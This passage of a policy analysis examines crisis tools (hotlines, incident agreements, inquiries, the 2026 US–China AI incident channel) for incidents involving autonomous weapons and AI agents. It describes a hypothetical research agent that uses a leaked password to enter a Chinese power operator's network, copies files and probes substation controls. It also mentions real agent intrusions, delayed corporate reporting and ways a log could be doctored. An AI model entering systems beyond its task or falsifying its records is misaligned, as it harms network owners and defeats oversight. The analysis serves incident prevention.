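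Merchant shipping has a partial answer. A new international code for autonomous ships has applied since 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory for states, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. While governments were still negotiating the code, *Autonomous unmanned transports* (2025), a policy paper from the marine insurers' association IUMI, reported that they had agreed to keep a human master responsible however a ship operates. The insurers expected a binding version in 2032 at the earliest. Navies could borrow the idea by naming an officer for each patrol whom the other side could contact. But that officer would be answering for decisions he might not have seen, so he would need access to the vessel's log.

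### Missile-test notices

Since 2005, an agreement has required India and Pakistan to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, at least 72 hours ahead according to *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022). It also keeps test flights away from the border. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and after the BrahMos crash many analysts wanted to extend it to them.

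The proposal is sensible, but it would not have produced a warning on 9 March, because nobody gives advance notice of an accident. It might have made that evening more tense. Senior Pakistani officers first thought a test had gone astray, according to The Caravan. If India had always announced its cruise missile tests, the lack of an announcement would have made this fairly reassuring explanation less plausible.

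India and Pakistan had not extended the agreement to cruise missiles two years later. According to Stimson, India wanted to avoid seeming to concede Pakistan's criticisms. Treating cruise missiles like ballistic ones would also have undermined India's position that its cruise missiles are not nuclear weapons.

Advance notice requires the owner to know where and when a weapon will fly. A government could announce the dates and outer limits of an autonomous system's patrol, but not its route. If a vessel were found outside those limits, both sides would have an early sign of error or compromise. But an owner planning a deliberate intrusion could announce false limits and blame the machine.

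### Joint and third-party inquiries

In August 2022 Pakistan's foreign ministry said India had never responded to its request for a joint inquiry. A joint inquiry would have let a rival study how India stores, programs and fires one of its main missiles. MyInd's *BrahMos missile misfiring into Pakistan cost India ₹24 crores* (2023) reports that the government called even a court-martial of the three officers "inexpedient", partly because the evidence was sensitive.

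As with A's logs, the refusal is weak evidence of whether the launch was deliberate. India might have found a neutral investigator easier to accept, especially one asked a narrow question, such as whether anyone had entered an order to fire. The outside researchers who examined OpenAI's agents worked under strict limits and still learned a lot. But India would have had to invite such an investigator while its politicians were trying to put the affair behind them, so governments would do better to agree before an accident on who would investigate and on what terms.

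The Indian inquiry examined 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024). An inquiry into an autonomous launch might find nobody who saw the decision being made, though investigators could replay the software if they had the right version and an unaltered log. Sharma contested the official account because it had cost him his job, and his lawsuit revealed most of what the public knows about the Indian launch. If a government blames its software and withdraws it, there may be no dismissed officer with a reason to contest its account.

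| Tool | What it needs | What survives autonomy | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and military hotlines | A caller who knows what happened, and someone with authority who answers | The caller can admit ownership, deny having ordered the act and describe what other systems are doing | The assumption that the caller can explain the act or stop the system |
| Risk reduction centres | Staff on duty day and night who can reach the right commanders | Fast, routine delivery of messages | The assumption that the owner knows early on that there is something to report |
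| The 1971 agreement on accidents | A duty to report before the cause is known | The duty to report an "unexplained" incident, if states extend it beyond nuclear weapons | A clear line between authorised and unauthorised acts |
| The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement | Captains who know the rules, read signals and use judgement | Minimum distances, standard signals and bans on particular manoeuvres | Rules that rely on prudence, and perhaps the legal definition of a warship |
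| Missile-test notices | An owner who knows the time and path in advance | Notice of trials and of the outer limits of a patrol | Notice of the exact route or target |
| Joint and third-party inquiries | Access to witnesses, records and the weapon, on terms both states accept | Examination of orders, tests and maintenance, and replay of the decision from a sound log | Testimony from a crew that saw the decision |

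## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Governments use military hotlines to share news about their own forces, but often neither government would know about an AI incident at first, because the system may belong to a company that has not yet noticed what the system did.

### From trade talks in New York to the summit in Shenzhen

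The idea for the channel came out of trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, a few days before President Xi Jinping's state visit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposal as a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and He also agreed to lead a wider dialogue on AI, and their teams held its first session during the same talks.

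Each government then published its own list of what the visit had achieved. The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day.

| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
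| The technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), a term it says both leaders agreed to use | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | Both agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Both agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The difference in name is probably harmless, since Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general. But if a cheap drone crossed a border because its navigation software failed, an unhelpful official could use the name as an excuse and say that nothing superintelligent was involved.

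China's statement adds, after its eight numbered results, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found the Chinese text light on details. For an armed vessel like A's, this memorandum may matter more than the AI channel, because navies would have to deal with the shot, whereas a finance minister and a trade negotiator lead the AI dialogue. The published texts do not connect the memorandum to the AI channel. An AI agent found inside a military network could fall under both, or each office could assume the other was handling it.

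In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general version from China's state news agency,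 in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", wording that is not specific to military use.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. As far as public reports show, the incident channel was not yet working in early December.

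### What the two governments have left open

Neither statement defines an incident. At the time, Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Experts have since suggested very different thresholds to VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both deliberate attacks using AI and research accidents.

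The Medicare break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A threshold based on harm would keep trivial incidents off the line, but it would also exclude an agent that had entered a hospital's network and not yet damaged anything, which is when a warning is most useful. Triolo's threshold could produce many notices, since OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. That may be an advantage, because daily use, as at the American and Russian risk reduction centres, would keep the line's operators in practice and give both governments some idea of what an ordinary accident looks like. The line is less suited to the deliberate attacks Sisson discusses, since a government that had ordered one would be unlikely to report it.

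It is also unclear who would answer calls on the channel. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither can be on call around the clock or interpret server logs. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Technical staff would understand the message but might have no authority to reply. China's staff on the defence hotline had that problem, and answered only test calls and greetings.

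Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, paraphrases Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying that either side should be able to "promptly" warn the other of serious incidents. This is the only public indication of how quickly they should do so, and it does not specify when the period for warning begins. If that period begins when a government learns of the incident, a company can delay the warning by not reporting the incident to the government.

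Triolo therefore argues that both countries first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. In the United States, six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to announce, by the same date, controls to stop their models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not include a deadline for telling the government when those controls fail. An auditor might find a break-in months later, too late for the information to be useful in the US–China channel.

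### How much rivals can expect from it

People who welcome the channel mostly have modest reasons. The researcher Christopher LaRoche called it "a step in the right direction" in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure today, it would be unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not an attack. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a small agreement could support later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET would have been content with a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

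Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He believes the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation hard. He still thinks the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely, but suggests that Trump's belief in an American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks.

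Beijing may also fear that safety talks will be used to slow its companies, and the timing in November gave it grounds for this. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese official could easily conclude that if he reported an accident at a Chinese laboratory, Washington would use it to argue for more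 restrictions.

American officials have a similar reason to stay silent, because a report of an accident might show a rival where an American model is weak. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The two governments could reduce the problem by promising not to use a notice as grounds for sanctions or export controls. Nobody could enforce such a promise, but a government that broke it would probably receive no more notices.

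McGuire may well be right about the limits of the relationship, but the channel would still be worth having because reporting an intrusion requires much less trust than agreeing to limit one's technology. The danger is that both governments will announce a channel without building the reporting system it needs, so that in a crisis the person who answers has no information about the incident.

### A hypothetical intrusion into a Chinese power network

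Suppose an American AI company is testing an unreleased model on research questions, including how much electricity a Chinese province will need next summer. The model can't find a published forecast. It comes across an exposed password, enters the network of the province's power operator and reaches a server that also connects to the controls of electrical substations. It copies some planning files and tries a few commands to see what they do, but doesn't cause a power outage.

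The operator's staff would see an intruder using an American server to explore the controls of their grid. Military hackers preparing for a war would do much the same, so China would start out far more suspicious than Australia was. The table assumes that the channel works well and that everyone involved is awake.

| Hours after the agent enters | What happens | What the next message needs to contain |
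|---|---|---|
| 2 | The operator notices the intruder and disconnects the server | From China: exact times, the address the traffic came from, a few of the commands, and a request to find the system and stop it |
| 3 | The American duty officer does not know whose system it is | From the United States: confirmation of receipt, a named contact, what he is checking and when he will write again |
| 6 | The cloud company names its customer, and the AI company finds the agent and stops it | The company's name, the minute the agent stopped, whether its other agents have entered Chinese networks, and every password and file the agent took |
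| 10 | The company copies its records before anyone can alter them | The agent's task and instructions, the times of its actions, and a digital fingerprint of the complete log |
| 24 | Chinese experts check the company's account | From China: moments chosen from its own log. From the United States: the agent's records for those moments |
| 48 | Part of the cause is still unknown | Corrections to earlier messages, what the company has changed, what it cannot explain, and a date for a fuller report |

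At hour three the duty officer could not yet know whether this was an American government operation, because the agencies that break into foreign networks do not keep an incident desk informed. He would be tempted to write that it was not, but having to withdraw that denial later would do more damage than admitting for a few hours that he did not know.

Truthful denials also carry a risk for Washington, because if it denied every intrusion it had not ordered, its silence about any other would amount to a confession. It may therefore refuse to comment on government operations at all, even when it has nothing to hide. Most of the evidence that an intrusion was an error would then have to come from the company's records.

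If the agent was still active on its networks, China can check the reported minute at which it stopped. A match would mainly show China that the danger had passed. It would also show that the company controls the agent, but not that the intrusion was an error, since anyone who had ordered the intrusion could stop the agent just as punctually.

The list of stolen passwords is better evidence of intent. A spy would want to keep the passwords for later, and handing over the list lets the operator change them. A spy could leave out the most valuable ones, but the operator's own logs might expose the omission. An incomplete list is therefore very risky for an honest company too. To avoid a correction like the one OpenAI had to make in Australia, the company would do better to write "we have found these so far and are still looking".

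### What the company could prove without revealing its secrets

The company will want to keep most of its log from a Chinese ministry. A digital fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, partly solves this problem. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single letter produces a completely different string. The company can fingerprint each log entry, combine these fingerprints into one for the whole log, and send only that one at hour ten. When it later discloses an entry, it also sends a few of the intermediate fingerprints. The Chinese experts can then check that the entry was in the log the company had at hour ten, without learning anything about the entries it withholds.

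China also has secrets to protect, since its full log would show which intrusions its monitoring detects and which it misses. It can avoid disclosing this by asking about a small number of moments, and a small sample can still catch falsified entries. If the company has falsified 5% of the entries that describe what the agent did on the operator's network, and China picks 60 of these entries at random, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. The company cannot change its entries to suit the questions because it has already sent the fingerprint.

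These checks work much less well for the question China cares about most, which is what the agent was told to do. China's own log records what the agent did on its network, so China can catch lies about that, but the log doesn't include the instructions the agent received in California. A government that wanted to disguise an attack would leave the recorded actions alone and replace only the entry that contained the order. The fingerprint would not expose this if someone made the change before hour ten.

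The company could close this gap by sending a fingerprint of its logs every hour to an outside body that records the date. After an incident, it could then show that the research question about electricity was in the log before the agent reached China. Nobody would have to read the logs unless there was an incident. Someone could still have written an innocent question as cover for an operation, but he would have had to plan this in advance and get the model to break in without telling it to. An independent expert whom both governments accept could look for signs of this in the complete record and report only the conclusion.

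Fingerprints also do not guarantee that a record is true. If an agent fakes a result and the log records it accurately, the log will pass all these tests until someone compares it with the victim's log.

### What an 84-day delay would do

If the American company took 84 days to report the agent in the power network, as OpenAI did with the Medicare break-in, there would be nothing to send through the channel for almost three months. If the network's operator had a 20% chance of noticing the agent each week, it would have a 93% chance of finding it before the company reported it.

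Beijing would then use the channel to ask about the intrusion, and the American duty officer would contact the cloud company. With luck, the cloud company would still have its records and the company's late admission would arrive within a day, though China would have less reason to believe it than an unprompted report. If the cloud company deletes its connection records after 30 days, the officer may have to answer honestly that he has found nothing. When the company admitted the intrusion weeks later, he would appear to have lied.

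During those 84 days, anyone who stole the passwords from the company could use them to enter the power network. The chance of an unlucky coincidence also grows with time. Suppose that on day 60 Chinese and American ships collide near Taiwan, and China's power operators search their networks for signs of an attack. They find that an American system got into the substation controls two months earlier. Nothing about the agent has changed, but Chinese officials now have a good reason to connect it with the collision.

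A legal deadline for a complete report would give companies a reason to keep checking before they told anyone, as OpenAI did. A better rule would require a short notice within a day or two of finding that an agent has entered a foreign system, with the explanation to follow. OpenAI's 48-hour report to New South Wales suggests that this is feasible. The rule could not help with intrusions the company has not noticed. The December accord's controls on unexpected access may matter more than any diplomatic text if they help companies notice intrusions sooner.

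### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The United States and China would use the channel to explain an incident after it happened. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, have proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement meant to reduce incidents between militaries. It is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement and would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and other systems behave when they meet. The rules could cover how close an autonomous vessel may come, how it signals and what it does if someone jams it. Governments can see whether a rival's vessel keeps its distance, even though they cannot inspect its software.

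B could infer from a single violation that something had gone wrong, but not whether A's vessel had malfunctioned or followed an order. Even that would be useful when nobody knows what normal behaviour for such a vessel is. The record of uneventful encounters would be more valuable. If A's vessels have broken the distance rule once in every 1,000 encounters, and then three of them break it in ten encounters during a crisis, the chance of that happening through independent faults is about one in eight million. B should then suspect an order, interference or a new fault that all the vessels share, perhaps from a software update. It could ask A a precise question about that update.

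The agreement would do little for AI agents in computer networks. States can agree on how near foreign warships may sail because they accept that those ships may be nearby, but they do not accept foreign agents in their power grids and are unlikely to negotiate rules of conduct for spies. Companies could instead give their agents a signed digital ID, so that the owner of a network knew at once whom to call. An agent that had strayed from its task would normally still carry the ID, whereas a spy would remove it. The ID would therefore be some evidence of error, at least until spies began using companies' agents.

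### Sharing information before an incident

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has explored a broader set of confidence-building measures for AI. Such measures are usually voluntary and include exchanging information about policies and testing, naming points of contact and holding regular talks. Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models is an example.

Specific information about known faults could help B's cabinet a great deal on the evening of the shot. If A had told B a year earlier that A's vessels sometimes mistake supply ships for warships in heavy swell, and the shot happened in heavy swell, B would have good reason to believe the shot was an error. The same explanation would be much less convincing if B first heard it after two sailors were dead. General statements of policy would not help, since A would publish the same assurances whatever it intended.

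But A would be telling a rival when its weapons fail, and B might use this information to defeat them or imitate the fault. The disclosure would also be awkward for A legally and politically, because the same evidence that shows A did not intend the incident would prove that it knew about the danger and deployed the vessels anyway. Governments will more readily share facts about civilian models, whose developers already publish some of their test results, so these models are a sensible place for the US–China dialogue to begin.

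### Automatic limits when fighting intensifies

Another idea is to limit what autonomous weapons can do on their own as a crisis gets worse. A navy could program its vessels to stop choosing targets and wait for a human when they detect firing nearby or lose contact with their commanders. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading after a sudden fall in prices. In the hypothetical clash between two fleets of underwater vehicles, such a limit would have stopped the fighting at the warning shots.

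Requiring A's vessels to stop for human approval after the first shot could also make later shots easier to interpret. If B knew about this limit, it could treat the first shot as a possible accident and a second as the result of either an order or a failure of the limit. None of the other measures would distinguish between shots as clearly. But B would have to know that the limit existed and was switched on, and A could disable it with a software change that outsiders couldn't see.

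Commanders also have good reason to object, because they most want their machines to react quickly during fighting, and an enemy who knew about the limit could paralyse a whole fleet with one shot. A could reduce this weakness by letting its vessels keep shooting down incoming missiles but not attack ships. A navy probably wouldn't accept a stricter limit, and under this one a vessel could still mistake an airliner for a missile.

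The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen would work in a similar way if the two governments wrote it down. If no major operation can begin without a human decision, a major attack is strong evidence that someone decided to launch it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human participation is enough. A single shot by A's vessel would probably not count as major. For larger incidents, the rule could do harm if one side followed it imperfectly, because its rival would then mistake a real malfunction for an attack that someone had ordered.

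### Showing that one can stop or recall a system

A could also demonstrate control over its vessels, for example by announcing that every vessel in an area will turn for home at noon and letting B watch. After the shot, this would reassure B about the other vessels. It would not show why the first vessel fired, because a navy that had ordered the attack could recall its fleet just as easily.

A demonstration in peacetime would be more informative, because A would be giving up an excuse. Suppose B has seen that A can stop any of its vessels within ten minutes. If one of them later fires once and stops, the shot may still be an error, but if it keeps firing for an hour, B can fairly conclude that someone in A chose not to stop it or had lost control of it, and A would have to show which. A government that planned to pass off attacks as malfunctions would be reluctant to give such a demonstration.

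A would need to keep the stop signal secret, because an enemy who copied it could switch off the fleet. The demonstration also does not cover vessels out of radio contact, such as submersibles on long patrols. A could program those vessels to return if they receive no signal for a set time, but B would have to trust that A had done so until they surfaced.
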